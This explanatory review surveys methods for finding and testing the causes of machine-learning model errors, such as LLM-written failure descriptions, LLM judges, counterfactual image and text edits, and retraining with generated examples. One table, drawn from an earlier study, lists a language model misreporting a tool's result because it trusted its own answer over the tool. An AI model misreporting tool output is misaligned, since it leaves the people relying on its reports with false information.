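An LLM judge, o3-mini, scored how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The researchers compared its scores with a person's using a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was high, at 0.838, but they checked only the descriptions from direct prompting.

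| Errors analysed | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
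| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct prompting, the simplest of the four methods, scored from 2.86 to 4.47 out of 5 at recovering known failure patterns. It came first or tied for first in five of the seven rows, but it came last for Claude 3 Sonnet's errors. IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even in a second round of tests with more information. Having more patterns to find did not make the task consistently harder.

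### What a score of 3 is worth

Stringham and colleagues read some of the descriptions to see what the scores mean in practice. They found that a 4 generally describes the pattern in enough detail, while a 3 often leaves out key aspects and can be misleading. These descriptions were scored against a MathCAMPS skill, multiplying and dividing fractions:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 4 | "contains a mix of fractions and whole numbers in multiplication or division" |
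| 3 | "requires careful interpretation of word problems involving sequential operations on fractions" |
| 2 | "requires operations involving complex fraction arithmetic, especially addition and subtraction" |

A developer who read only the second description might collect more word problems when the model needed training on multiplication. Some descriptions that scored 3 are even vaguer. IntegrAI, for example, described abstract algebra as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would fit most maths questions in MMLU. Since IntegrAI's averages were mostly about 3, many of its descriptions would probably not help a developer much.

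In the second round of tests, the four methods also received the reasoning that the models had written before answering. The results were mixed. With direct prompting, the score for Claude 3 Sonnet's errors rose from 2.86 to 3.48, but the score for Claude 3 Opus's fell from 3.92 to 3.00, and the score on MMLU health fell from 3.50 to 2.17.

Where scores on MathCAMPS fell, the descriptions contained more general statements about a problem's complexity or number of steps, and less about the mathematical concepts. For direct prompting, GPT-4o was instructed to avoid vague words such as "complex". These descriptions may be true, since long problems offer more opportunities for mistakes, but the known patterns were all school skills, so an accurate remark about length could not score well.

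### Recall leaves out invented patterns

Stringham and colleagues call their score recall, which normally means the share of known patterns that a method finds. Precision is the share of a method's descriptions that are correct. Suppose a sentiment classifier has two known weaknesses, sarcasm and double negatives. If one analyst names only those two and another also names eight weaknesses that don't exist, both have a recall of 1.0, but the second analyst's precision is only 0.2.

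The researchers partly limited this problem by having D5 and IntegrAI produce exactly as many descriptions as there were known patterns, so each invented description took the place of one that might have matched. But a developer wouldn't normally know how many patterns to ask for.

A broad description can also earn credit several times. In an example from the study's appendix, the judge compared "requires addition of fractions" with each of Claude 3 Opus's four known patterns, which all involve fractions, and gave it scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3. If a method had produced nothing else, its recall would have been:

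(3 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.75

IntegrAI's full set of descriptions scored only slightly higher on the same errors, at 3.00.

The example also leaves unclear how the researchers calculated the averages. Recall should be measured by finding the best-matching description for each known pattern. The example instead finds the best-matching known pattern for a description, which gives 3. If the researchers calculated the averages this way, a method could score well by describing one known pattern several times and missing the others.

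The score can also fail to credit true descriptions. GPT-4o had only one known pattern on MathCAMPS, which covered 11.2% of the model's errors, so a method that correctly explained the other 88.8% would have received no credit. This makes it hard to say whether direct prompting is really better than D5. D5 checks its descriptions against correct answers as well as errors, which should help it avoid false ones, but the score measures only whether descriptions resemble the labels.

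Every maths subject in MMLU had an error ratio above 0.5, so all of them counted as known failure patterns. A language model could therefore have achieved the high scores on MMLU maths by listing the subjects in the exam, without working out how the wrong answers differed from the right ones. To rule this out, the researchers could have given GPT-4o a random sample of questions and scored its descriptions in the same way.

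*GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a method for describing the errors of vision models such as object detectors, and reports both precision and recall. Its 102 descriptions had a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.74, according to an LLM judge. About a quarter of the descriptions therefore matched no known failure. Some of these may be invented, while others may be real failures missing from the list of known failures. The judge accepted any description related in meaning to a known failure, which is a looser standard than requiring the same meaning.

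False patterns can look convincing. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) searched for question features associated with language models' errors. On LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, an automatic search found groups of questions with error rates of 85% to 93%, but the paper's stricter procedure confirmed none of the features it tested there.

In a separate analysis of the same benchmark, 20 of 34 candidate features seemed to have a noticeable effect. Only one passed an ordinary significance test, and chance alone would produce one or two such results among 34 candidates. That feature's apparent effect was 0.36 in the data used for the search and 0.05 in data the researchers set aside.

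### Choosing true sentences from a fixed list

In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that can penalise false descriptions. Their main tests concern a vision model that assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street photograph. The model was trained on photographs of European cities taken in daylight and clear weather, so it has trouble with conditions such as darkness.

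The researchers wrote 148 sentences about what a street photograph might show, such as "An image taken at night". A sentence counts as a true failure description if the model's average performance on photographs that fit it is below its overall average by a set margin, which is the same idea as the performance gap. The correct answers therefore come from the model's measured performance rather than an analyst's opinion.

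The methods in this study choose sentences and don't write them. They group similar photographs on which the model had low confidence into 15 clusters, then use CLIP to select three sentences for each. Csurka and colleagues score the result in four ways:

- Average hardness ratio: the share of a cluster's chosen sentences that are true failure descriptions, averaged across clusters. This is a form of precision.
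- Average coverage ratio: the share of photographs in a cluster that a chosen sentence fits, again averaged. (This is not the same as coverage of the model's errors.)
- True positive rate: the share of all true failure descriptions on the list that the method chose, which is recall.
- Jaccard index: the number of sentences that are both true and chosen, divided by the number that are true, chosen or both.

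For example, if 60 sentences are true and a method chooses 40, of which 30 are true, its true positive rate is 30 / 60 = 0.50. Its Jaccard index is 30 / 70 = 0.43, because the denominator also includes the ten false choices.

The table compares two of the methods. "Best fit" chooses the sentences closest to each cluster. "Contrast" also uses the most similar cluster of photographs that the model classified confidently, and gives higher priority to sentences that fit the difficult cluster better than this one.

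| Photographs | Method | Coverage ratio | Hardness ratio | True positive rate | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildDash 2 (varied difficult conditions) | Best fit | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| WildDash 2 | Contrast | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| India Driving Dataset | Best fit | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| India Driving Dataset | Contrast | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night) | Best fit | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
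| ACDC | Contrast | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The clearest warning comes from the Indian photographs, where the best-fitting sentences described 72% of the photographs in their clusters, but only 2% of those sentences named a real weakness. Many mentioned things like rickshaws, which were common in the photographs but did not lower the model's performance enough to count as a weakness. Johnson and colleagues found the same problem with people's descriptions, which could fit most of the examples and still be false.

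Comparing errors with successes usually helped, but on ACDC it lowered the hardness ratio from 0.44 to 0.24. The model did badly on night photographs, but some of them were in clusters it handled confidently. Because "taken at night" fitted both kinds of cluster, the contrast method did not select it. An analyst who rejects a cause because it also appears among the successes can make the same mistake.

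The fixed list makes exact scoring possible, but a method can't find a failure that nobody put on the list. When Csurka and colleagues replaced their sentences for WildDash 2 with 74 that named only the dataset's labelled classes, five counted as true failure descriptions: tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. Darkness was one of the model's main weaknesses, but it could not appear because none of the 74 sentences mentioned it.

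GPT-3.5 generated a longer list of 1,016 sentences, which included many ways of saying that it was night, such as "mesmerizing moonlight". With this list, the contrast method's hardness ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.78, but its true positive rate fell from 0.48 to 0.07. The method could choose at most 45 sentences, so it could not find all the synonyms. Recall therefore depends partly on how often the reference repeats the same idea.

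The benchmark's reference answers also contain errors. Calculating performance at night requires knowing which photographs show night scenes, and checking every photograph against every sentence by hand would take too long. The researchers instead used two models that answer questions about images, and accepted a match only if both output yes. Compared with human labels on WildDash 2, this procedure missed 62% of the true matches and accepted 9.5% of the false ones. Because most sentences don't fit most photographs, accepting even 9.5% of the false matches can produce many errors.

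### When the reference or the judge is wrong

A description may get a low score because the reference label or the LLM judge is wrong. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in their own tests. They studied descriptions of a language model's internals rather than of its mistakes, but the scoring works in much the same way.

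A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers, called features, become active on particular kinds of text, such as city names. Li and colleagues trained language models to describe these features. An LLM judge then compared each description with a reference label that another language model had written from texts that activate the feature.

The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

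| Reason for the zero | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was wrong or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The description was wrong | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe reliably | 18% |
| The judge rejected an acceptable description | 11% |

Of 100 descriptions that a judge scored zero, only 27 clearly failed because of the describing model. Li and colleagues also attribute the zeros on rarely active features to the describing model, which raises its share to about 45%. The label or the judge still caused more than half of the zeros.

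In one case, a feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", but the reference label described it as responding to technical terms about computing. The trained model's description, "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts", was correct but received a zero because it didn't match the reference. The same problem occurred with the film reviews in Zhong and colleagues' earlier study, where a description that was better than the reference also lost marks.

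These percentages may not apply to error analysis, because automatically written labels for a model's internals are probably less reliable than the skill labels in MathCAMPS, which come from school standards. The researchers were also judging their own model's output, and they checked only the cases that scored zero. They would therefore have missed any wrong description that scored high because it matched a wrong label.

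Li and colleagues also tested descriptions against the feature's behaviour instead of the reference labels. They had another model predict from a description alone where the feature would be active, then compared the predictions with its real activity. Descriptions from the best trained model scored 45.6 and the reference labels scored 43.3, where 100 would mean perfect predictions. The trained model's descriptions were therefore at least as informative as the labels used to mark them wrong.

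## Testing whether the stated cause is the real one

A description can fit most of a classifier's errors and still name the wrong cause, as with the sarcastic reviews that all contained exclamation marks.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which "never" is a common sign of a contradiction. A classifier trained on these pairs may or may not have learned this pattern. A counterfactual test removes "never" without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives "contradiction" a lower probability across many pairs, the word was affecting its predictions.

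Several systems now have a language model propose causes and then test them automatically, but not all of the tests involve an edit.

### LADDER compares images with and without a feature

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, look for features that an image classifier depends on too heavily. Their system works on one class at a time, such as X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung:

1. Averaging: it takes the classifier's internal numbers for each image, averages them separately for the correctly classified and the misclassified images, and subtracts one average from the other.
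2. Retrieving: from a collection of captions or radiology reports, it picks the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference. They tend to describe things that the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack.
3. Proposing: GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and lists features that the classifier may rely on.
4. Checking: the system divides the images by whether they seem to have each feature, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the two groups.

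The classifier recognised a collapsed lung in about 98% of patients who had a chest tube, but in only 31% of those who didn't. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that looks for tubes will miss the patients who still need a diagnosis. In photographs of waterbirds, accuracy was 97.3% when the bird was flying and 68.6% when it wasn't.

LADDER tests only for an association, because it doesn't edit the images. Patients with chest tubes may differ from the others in several ways. For example, their lungs may have collapsed further, which would make the collapse easier to see. To test whether the tube itself affects the classifier, someone would have to erase it from an X-ray, or add one, and run the classifier again.

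The way LADDER divides the images may also exaggerate the gap. It scores each image for a feature using the classifier's internal numbers and sentences that resemble the correctly classified images. A low-scoring image is therefore more likely to be misclassified, even if the score is a poor guide to whether a tube is present. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues report that an ordinary classifier achieved 60.3% on patients without chest tubes, far above 31%. The two figures may come from different images or measures, but the difference is a reason not to take the 67-point gap literally.

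The same system can read patient records and file settings instead of captions. For a breast cancer classifier, it found a gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger ones, and one of 10 points between two ways of storing the X-ray's brightness values. These comparisons use the recorded values, so they avoid the problem with the internal numbers. A developer could test the effect of the storage format by converting an X-ray from one format to the other, but there is no comparable edit for a patient's age.

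Ghosh and colleagues also retrained the last part of each classifier on data balanced for the features that GPT-4o had named. The score on patients without chest tubes rose from 60.3% to 76.2%. This improvement doesn't establish that the tubes were the cause, because balancing the data for tubes also balances it for anything that usually comes with them.

### Editing the images instead

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) tests proposed causes by changing the images. It explains a classifier's decisions in general, but a developer could use the same test on errors.

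GIFT begins with a program that changes an image as little as possible until the classifier's label flips. A model that handles both images and text describes the difference between the original and the changed version. One such description is weak evidence. If a red metal ball turned brown and the label flipped, the classifier might be looking for red things, metal things that are red, or the absence of brown things. A language model therefore reads the descriptions from many pairs and proposes general explanations. Finally, an image-editing model adds each proposed feature to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, and the researchers count the labels that change:

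effect = (changes in the expected direction − changes in the opposite direction) / images edited

If 40 labels out of 200 change as expected and 10 change the other way, the effect is 30 / 200 = 15%.

To check the method against known answers, Zablocki and colleagues trained 12 classifiers on artificial scenes of coloured objects. Each classifier had a hidden rule, such as "contains a purple object". The true rule ranked first in 11 of the 12 cases. In the other case, the rule was "red metal object", but the language model proposed only "red object" (an effect of 42.9%) and "metal object" (11.6%). Editing showed that both guesses were partly right, but the researchers had to combine them by hand to get the full rule, which raised the effect to 61.6%.

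A second classifier labels faces as old or young. Here Zablocki and colleagues report both how strongly each feature goes with the label "old" and what happens when they edit it:

| Feature | Association with "old" | Effect of editing it |
|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 2.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 6.5% |
| Wrinkles around eyes | 20.7% | 6.5% |
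| Glasses | 16.5% | 11.5% |

Ranking these features by association almost exactly reverses their order by effect. The receding hairline has the strongest association but the weakest effect, and the reverse is true of glasses. Some of the effects may be small because an editing model removes features such as neck wrinkles less convincingly than it removes glasses.

The last test used a classifier that decides from a street photograph whether a car can turn right. Its creators had deliberately trained it to answer no when vehicles were in the left lane, which shouldn't matter for a right turn. GIFT found this bias, with an effect of 45%, but ranked "dense traffic" higher, at 51%. Adding dense traffic to a street probably puts cars in the left lane too, so a broad description can score higher than the precise one.

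*NEMO*, a 2026 benchmark, tests explanations of individual mistakes. A system explains in its own words why a vision model misclassified an image, and an LLM judge scores whether the explanation describes the factor behind the failure. *NEMO* criticizes earlier methods because they can only choose from a fixed list of sentences, as in Csurka and colleagues' tests on street photographs.

SciTX retrieves contrasting images, proposes several hypotheses about the error, tests each with one edit to the image, and keeps the hypothesis whose edit moves the prediction furthest towards the right class. Suppose a classifier labels a white dog on a sofa "cat" and gives "dog" a probability of 0.10. If making the dog brown raises this to 0.70 and replacing the sofa with grass raises it to 0.25, SciTX would select the dog's colour as the cause.

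SciTX did better than methods that choose from a list, with or without an added multimodal language model. AI practitioners also ranked its explanations first. The ranking is weaker evidence than the edits, because an explanation can fit the images and still be false, as in Johnson and colleagues' study.

The selection rule has two weaknesses. It compares hypotheses only with each other, so it would still select one if the best edit raised the probability from just 0.10 to 0.12. Requiring a minimum effect would solve this. The rule also favours edits that change a lot, which is why "dense traffic" ranked above the left lane. Comparing edits of similar size would help.

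### UNMASK and the shortcuts of text classifiers

Text is easier to edit than photographs, and a program can check exactly whether a word has gone. Ravuru and Srivastava use this to look for shortcuts, which are surface patterns that a classifier uses although they have no bearing on the task. A shortcut causes errors whenever the pattern points to the wrong label. UNMASK works as follows:

1. Proposing: a language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false, so nobody has to judge which inputs fit.
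2. Counting: a program keeps the patterns that are strongly associated with a label, provided that the association also holds in data it had set aside.
3. Screening: the program looks at inputs where the pattern points to the wrong label, such as pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions. It keeps the pattern only if the classifier predicts "contradiction" there more often than where "never" is absent.
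4. Editing: GPT-4o removes the pattern with as small a change as it can while preserving the right label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
5. Measuring: the pattern counts as a cause if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

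Ten patterns from MNLI passed the counting stage. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of them as causes for BERT, but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger initial training. Both classifiers were trained on the same dataset, so a description of the dataset alone couldn't have predicted the difference.

Neither classifier depended on one of the patterns, which covers sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of contradiction are ten times as high for these pairs as for others, so an analyst would notice the pattern and report it.

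The results for film reviews are harder to interpret. UNMASK found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels in two collections, and 13 of them occurred often enough to test. None counted as a cause. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the classifier is supposed to use words of praise and blame. The editing rule also makes this result likely. GPT-4o has to remove a word like "terrible" without changing the correct label, so it might write "awful" instead. The test then shows that the classifier doesn't depend on one particular word, but it may still depend heavily on words of that kind.

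An average near zero can also hide individual failures. Lippmann and colleagues' synonym attacks usually fooled BERT on film reviews, but their program searched each review for the most damaging words, while UNMASK averages over ordinary edits. To explain particular mistakes, a developer needs to edit the reviews where they occurred.

Flawed edits can also make a pattern look like a cause when it isn't one. In a manual check of 100 edits that UNMASK had accepted, 94 kept the right label. Suppose the other six turned contradictions into something else, and the classifier correctly lowered its probability of contradiction from nearly 100% to nearly zero. Those six edits alone would lower the average probability by almost 6 points, about twice the threshold for calling a pattern a cause. Errors like these could fully explain an effect of 4 points, but not one of 15.

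The evidence that the causal test improves repairs is less clear. Ravuru and Srivastava also retrained BERT to recognise toxic comments, using ten patterns to balance the data. When they dropped the one pattern that had failed a stricter editing test, accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose from 70.7% to 71.8%. Results with the remaining nine patterns varied by about 2 points between runs, so the improvement could be due to chance.

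### Thirty answers to each edited prompt

*Would this change your answer?* applies the same kind of test to language models that write text. These models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the researchers measure how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit.

In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B explained a program that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

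With the inputs 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. After an AI agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was evidently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

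The researchers found such cases with a pipeline called CHIVE. It collects 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour. For each case, Opus also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. An agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers in each. Another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer, and a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The whole investigation costs about $1.90, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

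Because the question is fixed, the agent cannot redefine the behaviour to suit its theory. It must also test rival explanations, which is stricter than looking for one edit that works. The researchers still expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they treat only the measured effect of each edit as established.

A further test checked whether a model can recognise the real cause without running the experiment. Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. The claim that an edit would change the rate counted as true if the edit had changed it by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if by no more than 15. The false claims were plausible, because the first agent had thought them worth testing.

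For Gemma, Opus correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. This is well above guessing, but a developer who trusted its judgement would be wrong about a quarter of the time. The researchers also gave Opus three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or as lists of features, but none improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions often included both the feature and the behaviour but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

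In one example, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The prompt contained "xqc" as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. Because "xqc" is also the name of a famous streamer, it would be easy to conclude wrongly that Gemma had picked a celebrity as an example. Opus had judged the cause correctly from the conversation alone, but changed its answer after one of the tools produced descriptions full of famous streamers.

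The researchers also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using the finished investigations as examples. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

### Is it harder to think of the cause or to recognise it?

The four odd behaviours that the researchers described to other models come from an earlier study, which had used an interpretability tool to find their causes. The table gives the number of attempts, out of ten, in which the right cause was the model's first guess or among its first three:

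| Behaviour | Cause | Opus 4.1: first / first three | Opus 4.5: first / first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering an English question in Russian | Translated questions paired with untranslated answers in the training data | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Misreporting a tool's result | The model had already worked out the answer and trusted it over the tool | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model had a rhyme in mind before starting the second line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
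| Repeating a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

Both models named the discovered cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every behaviour. The researchers expect that a leading model could almost always propose a roughly correct cause within 10 to 100 guesses. They conclude that telling true hypotheses from false ones is an important skill to improve.

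Four cases are too few to support such a general expectation. Ten attempts at the same case show how reliably a model solves it, but they don't add new cases. The researchers write that none of the causes is very surprising in retrospect, so the test may have contained only easy ones. They also wrote the descriptions of the behaviours after learning the causes. They left the causes out, but the details they chose could still have helped the models find them. A better test would use descriptions by people who don't know the answer and include causes that had surprised the experts.

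A possible cause can be tested only after it has been proposed, and this first step was hard for the driving classifier in GIFT. GPT-4's list of possible biases didn't include the actual one, vehicles in the left lane. People who saw photographs and the classifier's answers didn't think of it either. When they also saw edited photographs that had flipped the answer, 65% of them found the bias. GIFT's language model found it from written descriptions of the changes, but missed it when the descriptions covered each photograph separately.

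The two results probably differ because the available evidence was different. The Opus models had a clear account of one strange behaviour, while the people and GPT-4 had to find a pattern in a classifier's answers or guess without one. Error analysis usually starts in a situation more like the second.

But more evidence doesn't guarantee a correct hypothesis. In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025), a language model explained why a vision model was unsure about images. Even with an edited version of each image for comparison, its explanations were right only about a third of the time. It was fairly good at recognising noise and pixelation, but often missed problems with brightness, contrast and saturation. Further training on images paired with correct explanations improved its accuracy considerably.

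A language model that can explain an odd behaviour in three guesses may still need a person's help to find behaviours worth explaining. Getting Opus to pick out unexpected behaviour took the most manual work of any step in building CHIVE. Given only written instructions, it flagged uninteresting cases that were too similar. The researchers had to review its choices repeatedly and supply a pool of 185 examples.

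Another objection to putting recognition first is practical. A developer who can edit the input can test all the candidate causes, so they don't need a model that recognises the right one by reading. In CHIVE, the agent's 10 to 15 experiments cost about $0.96, so testing 100 guesses would cost roughly $6 to $10, plus the cost of running the model under study. Testing could be cheaper still for text classifiers, which give one answer per input. Recognising a cause without an experiment matters most when the experiment is impossible or expensive, such as when each guess requires retraining.

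The conclusion in *Would this change your answer?* is therefore much less convincing for a set of classifier errors than for a single, well-described behaviour. In Zhong and colleagues' tests of D5, too, checking GPT-4's guesses helped a lot but still left many failures.

### When an edit can't settle the question

An edit may change more than the suspected cause. Erasing a chest tube may leave a blurred patch on the X-ray, and rewording a sentence may change its length or tone. In CHIVE, an LLM judge flagged about one claim in ten because the edit changed several things at once. In a separate check, an agent redid the edits from a written description of their purpose. The result did not repeat for about another one in ten claims, so some effects depended on the exact wording.

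If erasing the chest tube changes the classifier's answer, a researcher can erase a patch of the same size elsewhere on the X-ray as a control. If the answer changes again, the damage to the image may be responsible. The researcher can also add the tube to other X-rays. The tube is a stronger candidate if removing it lowers accuracy and adding it raises accuracy than if only one of these happens.

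An error may also have more than one cause. Suppose a classifier labels a dog "cat" only when the dog is white and sits on a sofa. Changing either feature corrects the label, so each seems to be the whole explanation. If instead either feature is enough to cause the error, changing only one leaves the label wrong, so neither seems to be a cause. A researcher can distinguish these cases only by changing each feature alone and then both together.

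In a real classifier, two features can have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. In the test on faces, editing the hairline alone had an effect of 2.0% and editing the glasses alone 11.5%, but editing both had an effect of 24.6%, almost twice the sum. A system that discards every hypothesis with a small effect would have discarded the hairline before trying the combination. Zablocki and colleagues chose the combinations by hand, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 features to 1,225 for 50.

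UNMASK has the opposite problem. GPT-4o normally removes all the suspected patterns in a text at once, so one pattern may seem to cause an effect that comes from another. On toxic comments, all ten patterns passed this joint test for BERT, but only nine passed when GPT-4o had to remove one pattern and keep the others.

Some causes lie in the training data rather than the input, as with two of the four odd behaviours. Rewording the English questions might show a developer which ones trigger a Russian answer, but it would not reveal the faulty pairs in the training data. Making a white dog brown in a photograph can show that colour affects the label, but not that the training photographs contained no white dogs. To confirm such a cause, the developer has to inspect the training data, or change it and retrain the classifier.

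A wrong label is even more misleading. If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "dog", the classifier's correct answer counts as an error. A method like SciTX would then look for the edit that moves the prediction furthest towards "dog". It might find that lengthening the ears has the largest effect and report that the classifier failed because the ears were too short. The edit would change the prediction, but the explanation would be false because the classifier was right. A person can prevent this by checking the label before anyone tries to explain the error.

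## What the descriptions do for the people who use them

A description of failures can be useful before anyone knows whether it names the real cause. Developers can use it to write or collect new training examples, and it can help users learn when to distrust a model. Researchers have tested both uses, but mostly by comparing a language model's description with no description. These tests can't show whether a person's description would have worked as well.

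### Repairing a classifier

Lippmann and colleagues' retraining experiment had no condition without hypotheses, so it couldn't show how much the hypotheses contributed. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, included such a condition. Their system, also called DISCERN, looks for kinds of text on which a classifier does badly:

1. Grouping: it turns each text in a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training) into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters similar texts. It keeps only the clusters where the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
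2. Describing: GPT-3.5 reads examples from a cluster and describes what they have in common.
3. Checking: a second language model, Mixtral-8x7B, judges whether the description fits individual texts inside and outside the cluster.
4. Refining: GPT-3.5 sees which texts fit and rewrites the description. This ends when the description fits more than 80% of the texts in the cluster and less than 20% of those outside it, or after five rounds.

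For each description that passes, GPT-3.5 then writes new training examples to match.

One cluster from AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, included stories about a Pennsylvania law on blocking websites, the regulation of internet phone calls, and cities that build their own broadband networks. GPT-3.5's first description was "Sci/Tech news articles discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors". In the refined description, such issues "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider the second version more precise because it mentions debate, but a developer would probably use the two in the same way. Neither explains why the classifier gets these articles wrong. One guess is that a story about regulating phone companies looks like business news.

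The 20% limit is also loose when a cluster is small. In a set of 1,000 texts with a cluster of 20, a description could pass if it fitted 17 texts inside the cluster and 190 outside it. Only 8% of the matching texts would come from the cluster, and the classifier might do well on the rest. The check tests only whether a description fits the cluster. Measuring a performance gap would test whether the classifier does badly on the whole set of texts that fit the description.

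To find out whether the descriptions help, Menon and Srivastava trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on part of each of three datasets. They then added 500 or 1,000 examples written by GPT-3.5 and retrained it. In the condition without descriptions, GPT-3.5 imitated texts from the same clusters. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent:

| Dataset and examples added | Original classifier | No descriptions | First descriptions | Refined descriptions |
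|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question), 500 | 58.48 | 77.09 | 76.99 | 77.20 |
| TREC, 1,000 | 58.48 | 78.04 | 78.98 | 79.21 |
| AG News, 500 | 75.80 | 80.03 | 79.75 | 80.39 |
| AG News, 1,000 | 75.80 | 80.68 | 80.96 | 83.44 |
| Covid tweets (sentiment), 500 | 47.68 | 51.07 | 51.12 | 51.55 |
| Covid tweets, 1,000 | 47.68 | 48.08 | 48.60 | 49.06 |

The refined descriptions gave the best result in all six cases. With 1,000 new examples on AG News, accuracy was 80.68% without descriptions and 83.44% with them, or about one-seventh fewer errors. This difference was statistically significant, but in the other five cases the gain was only 0.1 to 1.2 points.

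Most of the improvement came from the new examples. With 1,000 of these examples, accuracy on TREC rose by 19.6 points without descriptions and by 20.7 with them. Even on AG News, nearly two-thirds of the improvement came without descriptions. This makes it more likely that GPT-3.5's examples in Lippmann and colleagues' experiment would also have helped without hypotheses.

Menon and Srivastava write that they measured accuracy on the validation set, where DISCERN also finds its clusters. If they used the same texts for both, the reported improvements are probably all overstated, because the new examples resemble the texts used to measure accuracy. The comparison between conditions should be less affected and, if anything, would favour the condition without descriptions, in which GPT-3.5 imitated those texts most directly.

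In the clusters that DISCERN tried to repair, loose descriptions led to more errors than using no descriptions. DistilBERT had misclassified a median of 73% of the tweets in these clusters. With 1,000 new examples, the median fell to 28% with refined descriptions, 31% without descriptions and 41% with GPT-3.5's first, looser descriptions. The order was the same on TREC, although all three figures were below 5%.

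The results for RoBERTa, a larger classifier, are less consistent. With 1,000 new examples, refined descriptions raised its accuracy on TREC from 85.3% to 88.5%. With 500 new examples on AG News, its accuracy was lower with descriptions (55.4%) than without them (58.9%), but it varied so much between runs that this difference means little.

### Simpler ways to choose new examples

A developer who can pay people to label more texts can instead use a description as a search query. Menon and Srivastava had Mixtral search a large pool of unlabelled texts for ones that matched DISCERN's descriptions, then added these texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. This worked better than adding random texts, especially on TREC and the tweets.

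But an older method, which picks the texts on which the classifier is least confident, mostly did better still, particularly when few texts were added. It needs no descriptions or language model. The descriptions caught up as more texts were added. They may still be useful here, because a developer can't tell from a list of low-confidence texts what kinds of text the classifier has trouble with. Picking low-confidence texts also misses unknown unknowns, which are errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

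Keywords came closer to matching full sentences than one might expect. Menon and Srivastava had GPT-3.5 write keywords for each dataset, matched each cluster to one of them, and used that keyword to guide the new examples. DISCERN's sentences did much better on TREC (77.2% against 71.9% with 500 examples), but keywords were slightly ahead on the tweets with 1,000 examples (49.3% against 49.1%). The sentences' advantage was statistically significant only on AG News.

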